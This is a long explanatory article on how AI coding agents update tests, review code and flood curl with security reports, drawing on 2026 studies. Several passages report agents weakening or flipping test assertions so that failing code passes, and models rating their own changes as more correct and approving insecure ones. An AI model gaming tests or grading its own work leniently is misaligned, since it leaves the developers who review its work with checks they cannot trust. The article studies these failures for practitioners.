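Codex's work on the jsoup commit shows how agents usually look for affected tests. It read the diff, searched for related tests and ran one test file, where a single test failed. It corrected the expected text and added a new test, which covered one of the developer's three situations. Then it ran the whole suite, found the other two failures and corrected them. It stopped once every test passed and enough of the changed code was covered. It never updated `unwrap`, and neither did Claude Code or OpenCode when given the same task.

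In this loop of running, failing and fixing, the agent looks at a test only when it fails. `unwrap` passed both before and after the change, so the agent wouldn't have found it however many times it ran the tests. Coverage doesn't help either, because the test does execute the new code but discards the line breaks before the comparison.

The experiment's prompt may have made this worse. It warned the agents that passing tests weren't enough, but it also told them to stop once the relevant tests passed and the changed code had adequate coverage. An agent required to list every test whose purpose the change affected, and explain why, might have noticed `unwrap`.

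A developer who suspects that a test is stale can run it against the old code. A test meant to check the new layout should fail there, but the `unwrap` test passes on both versions. This method only works on a short list of suspect tests, because most tests in a suite have nothing to do with the change and should pass on both versions.

Some tools try to produce that short list. Liu, Mohammadiha and Gay (2026) describe one they built with the telecoms company Ericsson in *An Exploration of Agentic Information Fusion for Test Maintenance Prediction*. It looks for tests that call the changed code, tests that share words with it, and tests whose plain-language summaries resemble a summary of the change. A language model merges the three lists, then compares each candidate with the change and drops those that seem irrelevant. The tool gives the tester a list of tests with a reason for each, but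 doesn't edit anything.

On 430 commits from 21 Ericsson projects, the tool's precision was 62.1% and its recall 61.3%, so a tester who relied on its list would miss nearly two in five of the tests that need work. It ran on Qwen3-Coder, a model from July 2025. Its F1 of 61.7% is higher than any in TEBench, but the task was easier in some ways. The tool only had to find existing tests to change or delete, and most of the test suites were small, averaging 2 to 118 tests depending on the project. Liu and colleagues also don't report stale tests separately.

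### Why another benchmark reports much higher scores

Wang, Wang and Nie (2026), in *TESTEVO-BENCH*, report that agents succeed at about three quarters of test updates. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 reached 74.4% and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, reached 74.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models date from early 2026, only slightly later than those in TEBench. Most of the difference comes from what the two benchmarks ask for:

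| | TEBench | TestEvo-Bench, update tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows | The code has changed and some tests may be outdated | Which tests to update and which parts of the code changed |
| Kinds of upkeep | Breaking, stale and missing tests | Breaking tests only |
| What counts as success | Changing the same tests as the developers | Making the listed tests pass on the new code |
| Best result | F1 of 49.4% | 74.6% success |

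TestEvo-Bench therefore skips the search, which the agents in TEBench did badly, and measures a part of the task that they did well. Shang and colleagues also scored whether the tests ran, giving half marks to tests that compiled but failed. On commits with breaking tests, the seven configurations scored between 91 and 99 out of 100. Even the lowest score means that all the tests passed in at least 81% of the tasks.

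Wang and colleagues left out stale tests because an edit to a passing test doesn't prove that the test was outdated. Developers revise passing tests for many reasons, from fixing typos to improving coverage. The same doubt applies to TEBench, which counts a passing test as stale if the developer edited it. Shang and colleagues removed commits whose test edits affected neither the results nor the coverage, but some optional improvements probably remain. The 35.8% may therefore somewhat understate how well agents find truly stale tests. The jsoup case does involve a stale test, since `unwrap` clearly ignored the new behaviour.

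An agent can make any test pass by removing the check, so a success rate based on passing tests can be misleading. Wang and colleagues looked for this problem by planting small faults in the changed code. The passing tests that Claude Code had updated caught 44.6% of the faults on average, compared with 46.2% for the developers' versions of the same tests. This suggests that the agent mostly kept the checks, although the researchers could plant suitable faults for only about half of the tests.

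The benchmark also has 746 tasks in which the agent writes missing tests. Each new test must pass on the new code and fail on the old code. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both succeeded 77.5% of the time. Another 19.9% of their tests passed on both versions, even though the prompt explicitly required tests that fail on the old code. The agents had help here as well, because the prompt gave them the file and name of each test to write, while in ordinary work an agent first has to notice that a test is missing.

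### Tests that follow the old behaviour

To update a test, an agent also has to know which behaviour is now correct. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) took short programs for which a model had already written a full set of passing tests. They changed one line in each program to alter what it did, for example by replacing a plus with a minus, then asked the same model, in a fresh session, to write tests for the new version.

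One of the programs reads a number n, followed by n pieces of text, and counts how many different ones there are. The researchers changed its loop so that it skips the last piece:

```python
for _ in range(n - 1):  # originally range(n)
```

GPT-5.2 wrote a test that enters ten different pieces of text and expects the answer 10. The changed program reads only nine of them and prints 9, so the test fails.

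Across eight models, 23,977 of the 119,163 tests written for changed programs failed. Of the failing tests, 23,737 (99%) passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that session. The researchers conclude that the models had learned familiar programs during training and reproduced tests for those instead of following the code they were given.

That may well be part of the explanation, but a careful programmer might also write the failing test. A program that reads the number 10 and then stops after nine items looks like it has a bug. Nobody told the models that the change was deliberate, and if it was a mistake, the test that expects 10 is the right one.

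This also helps to explain why Charoosaei and colleagues found the opposite problem, tests that enforced planted faults. Their code came from large scientific and data libraries, where the intended behaviour is hard to guess from a few lines. Haroon and colleagues used short solutions to programming puzzles, whose purpose is often obvious. Models seem to base a test's expected value on what the code does when they can't tell what it is for, and on the usual purpose of such code when they can, and either approach can produce the wrong value.

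The average pass rate fell from 100% on the original programs to 66.5% after the one-line changes, but this drop overstates the effect of the changes. The researchers had kept only programs whose first set of tests all passed, so a second set would probably have done worse even if the code hadn't changed. The pass rate also fell, to 78.9%, after edits that didn't affect behaviour, such as renaming variables or adding an empty branch.

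Newer models did not always have higher pass rates. After the code's behaviour changed, 82.9% of the tests by GPT-5 Mini (released in August 2025) passed, compared with 56.2% of those by GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Because it is unclear which behaviour is right, a higher pass rate means only that a model followed the changed code more closely.

The models in this experiment saw neither the old code nor the diff. A developer can remove most of the guesswork by giving the agent both, saying that the change is deliberate, and describing what the program should now do.

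### Change the code or change the test

TEBench and TestEvo-Bench do not measure whether agents can correctly decide if the code or a failing test is wrong, because their prompts state that the code is up to date and forbid the agent to edit it. In ordinary work, a developer who asks an agent to make the tests pass leaves it free to change either the code or the tests.

Suppose an agent extends the shop's return period from 30 days to 60, and two tests fail. The first expects the shop to refuse a return after 40 days. The new rule contradicts it, so the agent should update the test. The second expects the shop to refuse the return of an engraved mug after five days, because customers can't return personalised items. It fails because the agent dropped that exception when it rewrote the function, so the agent should repair the code. But it could also make the test pass with this edit:

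```diff
-    assert can_return(engraved_mug, today) is False
+    assert can_return(engraved_mug, today) is True
```

The correct update to the first test also changes `False` to `True`, so the two edits look almost the same in a diff. A reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing the rule for personalised items or finding out why the test was there. If the reviewer approves both, customers can return engraved mugs, and the project loses what may have been its only written record of the rule. Deciding whether a failure points to a real bug is a large part of triage.

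Edits to existing tests deserve more attention than new tests. Either can enforce a mistake, but a bad edit also removes a check that used to work. Agents edit existing tests less often than developers do, so there are usually few such edits to read. A reviewer can start with changed expected values and ask which requirement changed. If the agent's task doesn't explain the new value, the code may be wrong.

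### What helps an agent repair a test

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, studied what a model needs to know to repair an outdated test. They collected 500 broken tests from commits made to 15 Java projects between May 2024 and April 2026. They gave three models different amounts of information and counted how many of the repaired tests passed.

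GPT-5.4 (March 2026) repaired 31.4% of the tests when given only the error messages, 64.2% when also given the changes in the relevant code files, and 69.0% when given related unchanged code as well. DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) and Qwen3-Coder (July 2025) improved similarly.

The unchanged code matters because a test can break when code it calls only indirectly changes. In one commit to Druid, a database project, developers changed 18 functions. The broken test called two of them directly, but the failure came from another class, which had started to store an original record instead of a copy. The test reached that class only through code that nobody had changed.

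Examples of similar tests from the old version didn't help, and in one setup they lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 60.8% to about 25%. Developers often update similar tests together, so the examples probably contained the same outdated code as the broken test. An agent that updates a test suite one file at a time could have the same problem if it imitates other tests in the project.

Trying a second time with the error message from the first attempt helped, and produced most of the gain from retrying. The usual agent loop handles this part of the work well.

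The researchers also looked for repairs that passed only because they weakened the test. They had a language model compare repairs with the developers' own versions, and one researcher checked a sample of 382 by hand. The model and the researcher agreed on 375, of which seven, or about 2%, had weakened the test. This result is reassuring for outdated tests, but it doesn't show how often an agent would rewrite a test like the one for the engraved mug, where the code is at fault, because the developers had updated every test in this benchmark themselves.

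Chen and colleagues then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, 27 especially hard cases. Each came from a commit that changed at least 100 Java files, and GPT-5.4 had failed to repair any of them without an agent. Codex repaired 12 by itself and 20 when it received the error messages, the relevant code changes and the related code. With so few cases, the true gain could be anywhere from 11 to 48 percentage points. The result still suggests that an agent free to search a whole project doesn't always find what it needs.

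Some of the failed attempts changed the wrong part of the test. In one case, a class now needed more information to start, so the test's setup no longer matched it. Without the extra context, Codex rewrote the part that checks the results instead of the setup. In another, it replaced the startup procedure that the test was supposed to exercise. Neither attempt worked, so nobody would have merged them. But if an edit like the second one had passed, the suite would have kept a test with the same name that checked something else. A reviewer can catch this by reading the whole edited test, including its setup, and checking that it still tests what it was written to test.

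### When agents build on their own changes

A mistake that the tests miss becomes part of the code the next agent works on. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured the effect of this with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. It has 100 sequences of three real changes each, from 50 Python projects.

Each agent worked on the second and third change in every sequence twice. One run started from code in which the project's developers had made the earlier changes, and the other from code in which the agent had made them itself. The task, the model and the tests used to check the result were the same in both runs. This paired design separates the effect of the inherited code from the difficulty of the task. The comparison covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models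 from mid-2026, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own changes (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the other direction.

The gap widened to 14.0 points when the researchers also required all the tests from earlier changes to pass. They then split the results by the state of the agent's own code at the start of the task:

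| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs of runs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The middle row looks dramatic partly because, to count as successful, an agent that started with a failing earlier test had to repair it as well as complete the new task, although nobody had asked for the repair. But even if only the new task counts, agents did 7.6 points worse when they started with a failing test. In one example, an agent wrote code that lost the line endings when it split a text into lines, then copied the faulty code when its next task needed the same step.

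In the bottom row, where the agent's earlier changes had passed all their tests, its code was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. On the new task alone, agents did 1.4 points worse when starting from their own code. That difference could easily be chance, though the data don't rule out a loss of up to 4 points.

The agents could not see the tests used to judge their work, so they could not tell that an earlier one was failing. They also completed only 11% to 53% of the first tasks, depending on the system and the model, and their unsuccessful attempts stayed in the code. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the previous step. A team with working CI would have stopped many of these changes before anyone built on them. The experiment shows the harm of building on unchecked work, and Pan and colleagues sensibly recommend that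 teams keep the tests from earlier tasks and run them after every change.

Passing tests don't guarantee that a change will keep working as the code around it changes. One project, which reads schedules for automatic jobs, used names that no longer exist in Python 3. The developer defined replacements once for the whole file. The agent replaced the names only in the places that the task exercised, and both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. By the third task, the file contained new code that relied on the developer's definitions. In the agent's version, 8 of the 10 tests failed with an undefined name error.

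The study doesn't show whether agents' code is harder for people to maintain, because in every sequence the system that inherited the code had also written it. When agents succeeded from both starting points, the median difference in the amount of text they used was about 3%. The amount of text is a poor guide to human effort, because a developer may need an hour to understand a file that a model can process in seconds. Pan and colleagues nevertheless advise practitioners that they don't need to review agents' code for style or structure to protect later maintenance. Their results support this only for projects that agents alone maintain, and only over three changes. The gap on new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, and longer sequences might reveal problems that three changes don't. Researchers could study the effect on people by giving developers the later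 tasks and measuring how long they take from each starting point.

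## Sorting failing tests and automated review comments

When a test fails, a developer has to work out whether the code is wrong, the test is wrong or the behaviour changed on purpose. When the agent extended the online shop's return period to 60 days, the outdated test for a return after 40 days and the correct test for the engraved mug both failed. They failed with the same message: expected `False`, got `True`.

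### Why no automatic rule settles it

Always trusting the new code would give the wrong result for the mug, while always trusting the old test would block the 60-day period. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, explain the difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of oracle. The implicit oracle covers failures such as crashes, which are wrong whatever the program is for. The general oracle is the program's correct behaviour, which is usually "vague and informal, even unstated". If nobody wrote down that customers can't return personalised items, a tool can detect that the behaviour changed but can't determine which version the shop wants.

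Software is better at finding what triggered a failure. This can save a lot of time with integration tests, which run several parts of a system together. Developers at Google often need more than an hour to diagnose one of these failures and sometimes more than a day, partly because a failing test has a median of 16 log files. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sends the logs to Gemini and posts the likely cause next to the code under review, typically within a minute. Three experts judged it right about 64 of 71 failures, and important logs were missing for the other seven. After Google introduced the tool across the company, developers marked its diagnosis "Not helpful" in 5.8% of cases.

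In the shop, such a tool could report that the return went through because the exception for personalised items is gone, but someone would still have to decide whether the exception should have been removed.

### Tests that are meant to fail

Most generated tests pass when first written and are kept in the test suite to protect against later mistakes. Meta also generates catching tests, each written for a single change and meant to fail on it. A test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code is a weak catch. If a real bug causes the failure, the test is also a strong catch. The 40-day test would be only a weak catch, while the mug test would be a strong one.

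Here is how the process would work for the shop's new return period:

1. A language model reads the change, its title and its summary, and infers what the change is for. It then lists ways the change could go wrong, such as losing the exception for personalised items.
2. The system plants a matching fault in the old code for each risk. In this case, it deletes the exception.
3. It generates a test that passes on the old code and fails on the version with the planted fault. A test that tries to return an engraved mug and expects a refusal does both.
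4. It runs the test on the real change. If the agent did drop the exception, the test fails and becomes a weak catch.
5. Automatic assessors estimate whether the failure points to a real bug. A rule-based assessor looks for known patterns. For example, a broken mock suggests a false alarm, while a refactor that changes behaviour suggests a bug. Language models also judge the failure from the test, its output, the change and the inferred purpose.
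6. An engineer looks through the best candidates and messages the author of the change: "The shop used to refuse returns of engraved items and now accepts them. Is that expected?" The author needs to look at the test only if the answer is no.

Meta runs this overnight on the previous day's changes that a separate model has flagged as risky. Meta (2026) says these tests need no maintenance because they never join the codebase. But discarding a test also discards the rule it checked, so the shop would benefit from keeping the mug test.

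Because each test must pass on the old code, the method can find only existing behaviour that a change has broken. It would miss a mistake in an entirely new feature, such as the shop's first vouchers.

### What Meta found

Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 tests generated in five ways. Of these, 231, or about 1%, were weak catches. The process above had the highest rate of weak catches, at 6.4%. A simpler version, which treats the whole change as if it were a planted fault, had a rate of 2.5%. Tests generated to protect against future mistakes, without any information about the change, had rates of 0.8% to 2.0%.

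Meta's engineers also sorted 600 weak catches by hand. They found that they could safely discard those with the lowest scores from the language models, which cut human review by about 70%. The models were right about more than 98% of the failures they dismissed, but the researchers point out that this is weak evidence that the filter works. Nearly all the failures were false alarms, so a tool that dismissed everything would have scored about as well. The researchers believe the filter discarded no real bugs, which matters more than the 98% figure.

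The assessors hardly agreed with each other. The researchers suggest each one picks up different signs of a bug, but low agreement can also mean some scores are mostly noise. To check, they compared changes that human reviewers had accepted with changes that were rejected, abandoned or sent back. With the simpler method, all three assessors suspected real bugs more often in the second group. With the method that works from a list of risks, none of the three differences was statistically significant. The evidence for the filters is therefore weaker for the risk-list method, which produced more catches.

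From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team contacted engineers about 41 failures. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused severe failures in production. People had chosen which failures to send, so a fully automatic system's success rate might be lower than one in five.

### What a false alarm costs

The other 33 messages were false alarms. Engineers said that dismissing one took no more than a few minutes. If it took five, the cost for each real bug would be:

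```text
33 false alarms × 5 minutes = 165 minutes
165 minutes / 8 real bugs   ≈ 21 minutes per real bug
```

The result depends heavily on the five minutes:

| Time per false alarm | Total for 33 | Per real bug | Per severe bug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 33 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 165 minutes | 21 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 33 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |

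Whether the checking is worth the time depends on the harm each bug would have done. Preventing an afternoon-long outage of the shop's checkout is worth eight hours of checking, but catching a misplaced comma in a confirmation email isn't worth even 21 minutes. Meta limits the process to risky changes because generating so many tests takes a lot of computing power, and this limit probably also makes the bugs it finds more serious.

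The share of messages that point to real bugs matters just as much. If only one in 100 did, engineers would dismiss 99 false alarms for each real bug, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. Filtering out false alarms can therefore save more time than dismissing them faster, as long as the filter keeps the messages about real bugs.

Becker and colleagues also consider how long a message takes to answer. An engineer can quickly say whether a value should have changed from true to false. Checking whether some items in a large data structure should have changed order takes far longer, so the team needs to be much surer that a bug is real before asking about it.

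The 165 minutes don't include the work of the people who chose the messages. At five minutes each, sorting 600 weak catches by hand takes 50 hours, and a 70% reduction still leaves 15 hours. The 165-minute figure also holds only if the author knows what the change was supposed to do. A developer who delegated the work and only skimmed the diff may have to investigate before answering, which could take an hour instead of five minutes. Becker and colleagues see some value in this extra work, because an unexpected result makes the engineer look at the code again.

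### How developers respond to AI reviewers

Comments from AI reviewers need the same sorting. A comment may identify a real problem, reflect a misreading of the code, or flag something the developer did on purpose.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers left in 341 popular Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

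But "resolved" only means that someone closed the thread, with or without changing the code. Developers also accept comments and leave the threads open. The researchers read 470 unresolved threads in which a developer had replied, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the comment was wrong.

The projects' most active contributors wrote 72% of the replies defending deliberate choices (81 of 112) but accounted for only 60% of the whole sample (284 of 470). This suggests that recognising such a choice takes knowledge of the project. A newcomer might accept the same review comment and undo a decision made for a good reason.

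*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of CodeRabbit, reports much less favourable results. It covers 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received a reply from a developer. Developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the remaining 7.3%. Of the rejected comments, 43.3% reported a problem that didn't exist. For example, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that loads pages of results, but the server decides when there are no more pages. Another 23.7% concerned a deliberate compromise, such as leaving out error handling in a prototype.

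CodeRabbit may be worse than Copilot, but the two studies also measured different things. Lin and colleagues excluded the more than 90% of comments that got no reply. Developers can fix a real problem without replying, but they often explain why they disagree, so the remaining comments probably include too many rejections. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years to September 2025, so today's automated reviewers may do better.

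Developer ratings are also incomplete. *HalluJudge* (2026) collected 2,000 comments by Atlassian's AI reviewer, and developers had given a thumbs up or down to only 557 of them. About two thirds of these ratings were positive, but they don't show what developers thought of the other 1,443.

### Missed problems and extra work

Developers complain about false alarms less often than about missed issues or long, complex comments. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed survey responses from 2,590. Over half (54%) said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, 53% found the comments too long or complex that often, and 35% found them inaccurate that often.

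Human reviewers can report a problem the AI missed only if they find it some other way, so AI reviewers may miss more than these answers suggest. The risk of missed problems also limits how far a team can cut false alarms, because an AI reviewer told to comment only when it is very sure will probably miss more.

In the same survey, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments are valid or relevant, and 56% said they dismiss or flag unhelpful ones. Still, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

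Overall, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't. This may be because people with too much to review are more likely to try AI, so the survey doesn't show that AI review made the problem worse.

### Tuning the reviewer

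Teams can start by telling the reviewer what matters to them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 55% had used or seen instructions written for a particular team or project. A quarter fed corrections from human reviewers back into the instructions or the material the reviewer works from. The shop could add an instruction that prototypes don't need full error handling.

The form of the request also affects how often models reject code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six models on programs that a benchmark listed as correct. The models rejected 10.6% of them when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Some of the rejected programs had defects, but the rejection rate also rose for programs that were correct, from 3.7% to 5.9%.

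In the data from Cynthia and colleagues, however, developers acted on 75.5% of comments that came with a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those without one. A team could ask the model for a verdict first and request a fix only when it finds a problem. This might avoid some of the extra false alarms, though the experiment didn't test it.

Some teams use less AI review. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues let his review agent post comments by itself until "it went nuts" and his coworkers complained. He now runs it on his own computer and sorts through the comments before anyone else sees them.

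### Filtering comments before anyone reads them

The Japanese company GA technologies has built a filter into Kleene, its AI reviewer, which developers run on their code before they open a pull request. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, describe three questions that Kleene's review agents must answer before reporting a problem. Could it cause a fault in production or extra work later? Does it affect others who write similar code? Would the reasons persuade the developer? Kleene shows the comment only if all three answers are yes, and otherwise just records it. Over 65 days, it withheld 5,590 of 13,287 comments, or 42%.

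Another option is to train a filter on developers' past reactions to review comments. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, and the best reached an F1 score of 76%. That is only slightly better than the 72% a filter would score by blocking every comment, since developers rejected 56.3% of them. A trained filter also learns to repeat developers' mistakes. If they often dismiss valid security warnings, it will learn to hide them.

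### Tracking whether comments help

Counting comments is a poor way to find out which instructions are worth keeping. Kleene uses rules that a language model extracts from human reviewers' past comments, and it names the rule in each comment based on one. Asada and colleagues examined 79 of these comments and found that 45 didn't ask for any change. One comment noted that a rule against repeated code applied, but asked for nothing because the team already had a ticket for the problem. In a simple count, this comment would be counted as a success for the rule.

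Of the 464 rules that Kleene had a chance to apply, 259 appeared in at least one comment, 195 in a comment that Kleene didn't withhold, and 94 in a comment followed by a recorded code change. A recorded change doesn't necessarily mean that a developer agreed with the comment, because Kleene has an automatic mode that makes repairs without asking the developer.

The company couldn't reliably predict which rules would be useful. When the researchers ranked the rules by properties known in advance, the top half contained 53.8% of those that later produced a comment Kleene didn't withhold. A random half would have contained 49.2%, and the difference could be due to chance. A team therefore has to try its rules and remove those that don't help. But a rule that has never been triggered may still be valuable if it covers a rare but serious fault.

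Someone also has to check that accepted comments lead to the right fix. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 34% used AI to check whether earlier comments had been addressed. This can save time on simple corrections, but it gives the AI another part of the review.

### When one model writes, reviews and judges

In many organisations, agents already review code they wrote themselves, and they may be too lenient with it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated code changes as more correct and less risky when the conversation presented the changes as their own. They also approved insecure changes more often.

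Starting a new session for the review may help find more errors than reviewing in the same session, but the evidence is weak. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that it did. When the same researcher reanalysed the data without one doubtful run, the difference was small and could be due to chance.

A reviewer from another company may help more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. Ten of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models. A single review by GPT-5.4 wasn't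 significantly better than one by Claude in a fresh session, and neither was one by a cheaper model.

Repeating an automated review isn't always useful. Many developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues found it helpful to run several passes or agents. But Song cites an earlier experiment in which a second round by the same model raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. In another small trial, later reviewers could see the earlier conclusions and agreed with them. Separate reviews that don't share their conclusions seem a better use of the extra computing time.

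The risk grows when a model also filters the objections a person sees. Suppose the agent treats the 60-day period as applying to everything the shop sells and drops the exception for engraved mugs, and a reviewing agent flags the change. If a third agent works from the same assumption, it will classify the change as intended and dismiss the objection, and the developer will never see it. Using models from different companies doesn't solve this by itself. Meta's assessors include models from three companies, but they all receive the same inferred purpose, and a mistake in it could mislead them all.

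A person should therefore answer objections that depend on what the change is for, while a model can dismiss those that a test or the code clearly disproves. Keeping the dismissed objections and checking a random sample also helps, but the sample has to be fairly large. If a developer reads 50 dismissed comments and finds no real problem, as many as 6% of all the dismissed comments could still be real problems (at 95% confidence). For the 5,590 comments that Kleene withheld, that would be more than 300.

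## Sorting contributions and bug reports from outside

A company can adjust its own AI reviewer or switch it off, but an open-source project can't control the agents that strangers use. Anyone can send the project a bug report or a pull request, and an agent can write one in minutes. A maintainer, who decides what goes into the code, then has to read the submission and judge whether it is right.

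The effort needed to find a bug used to limit the number of reports. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl. Stenberg said that people once had to spend a lot of time finding a security flaw before they could report it. Asking a model to find one takes almost no effort, and many people believe the answer. Often a single person has to deal with the reports, since the median project has one maintainer. A reviewer surveyed by Rahman and colleagues called it unfair when a change "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour."

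Many developers share that complaint. Rahman and colleagues cite Baltes and colleagues, who analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about "AI slop" (low-quality generated content) and found that friction in code review was one of three main themes. In a second paper, Baltes and colleagues treat reviewers' attention as a shared resource that is easy to overuse, because each extra submission benefits its sender but leaves less attention for everyone else waiting for a review.

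### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars and televisions contain it, and the project estimates that there are 30 billion installations. A serious flaw could therefore do a lot of damage, so security reports take priority over the project's other work.

In April 2019, curl began paying for reports of real vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 paid in rewards. Over 15% of submissions used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 that share fell below 5% while the number of reports more than doubled.

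Some of the bad reports were hard to recognise. In May 2025 one described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. It included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, but it named a curl function that did not exist, and the output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it. Signs of AI writing don't prove that a report is false, because people also use AI to translate real findings into English. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg gives this as part of the reason a well-written bad report takes longer to dismiss.

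Stenberg tried several countermeasures before giving up on the bounty. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Publishing the worst reports to shame their senders helped a little. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve HackerOne submissions in the week before 20 December 2025, and the team had confirmed none of them. He felt he had done nothing that week but handle security reports.

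curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. Stenberg suspected money attracted the bad reports, but the evidence is mixed. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and saw no meaningful increase over the previous year. Someone at his talk worked on a project that had never offered a bounty, yet its security reports had risen by 600%. In early February Stenberg thought ending the payments might not make much difference. The flow of reports later dropped substantially, but he couldn't tell why, because curl had moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time.

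Some people suggested charging a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected this because international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. On GitHub, the team could not discuss a report out of the reporter's sight or publish rejected reports.

### Why better reports made more work

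The reports changed that same month. On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem. Nearly every report now involved AI, but most were very good, and 15% to 16% described a real vulnerability. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

Ending the bounty probably doesn't explain the improvement. Stenberg said that curl had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". In his informal poll, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. So many projects are unlikely to have changed their own rules in the same month.

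His figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose curl received 100 reports in some part of 2024. In May 2026, Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, put the current rate at four to five times that of 2024 and twice that of 2025, which gives these numbers for periods of equal length:

| | Reports | Share confirmed | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 100 | about 15% | about 15 |
| 2025 | 200–250 | under 5% | under 13 |
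| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 15–16% | 60–80 |

The team therefore had roughly six times as many vulnerabilities to handle as a year earlier. It also received more reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities, because the total grew faster than the share of bad ones fell. The 2025 figure may be a little low, since it may not include some good reports that came by email that year.

A confirmed vulnerability takes far more work than a false alarm, which the team can close once it has shown that the report is wrong. For a real vulnerability, Stenberg has to judge how serious it is, write a fix, find which version introduced the flaw, and write a public advisory, while discussing all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. By May, with more than one report a day, this took up almost all his days. He was already used to 50-hour weeks, but his wife was worried about his hours for the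 first time.

Many reports are neither vulnerabilities nor false alarms. In one week in April, the team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Reports often described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Those are worth fixing, but someone first has to establish that they aren't security problems. Reporters using similar tools also find the same flaws, so the team gets detailed duplicates.

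Some people tell Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He replies that a real flaw endangers users however someone found it. Even trivial flaws are hard to refuse, because reporters can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the international list of known vulnerabilities. One reporter appealed in February 2026 over a bug that curl had fixed in December and considered harmless. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing with curl in late June.

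### A month off and a new policy

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with a paid support contract. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to pull requests and parts of the code they had neglected. No companies bought support contracts to keep their access, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried.

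The pause didn't remove the risk of serious flaws. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. curl rated the flaw high severity, the first with that rating since 2023, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. That release, on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities. The same report sent at the start of July would have waited a month.

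Since 26 October, curl has required people to report minor and medium vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, and only more serious ones privately. Stenberg says the change won't reduce the work on each report, but he hopes more people will share it. Attackers can now see a flaw before users have the fix, a risk he accepts because these flaws do limited harm. The maintainers have also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, since every one they publish sets off checks and updates at companies around the world.

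### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

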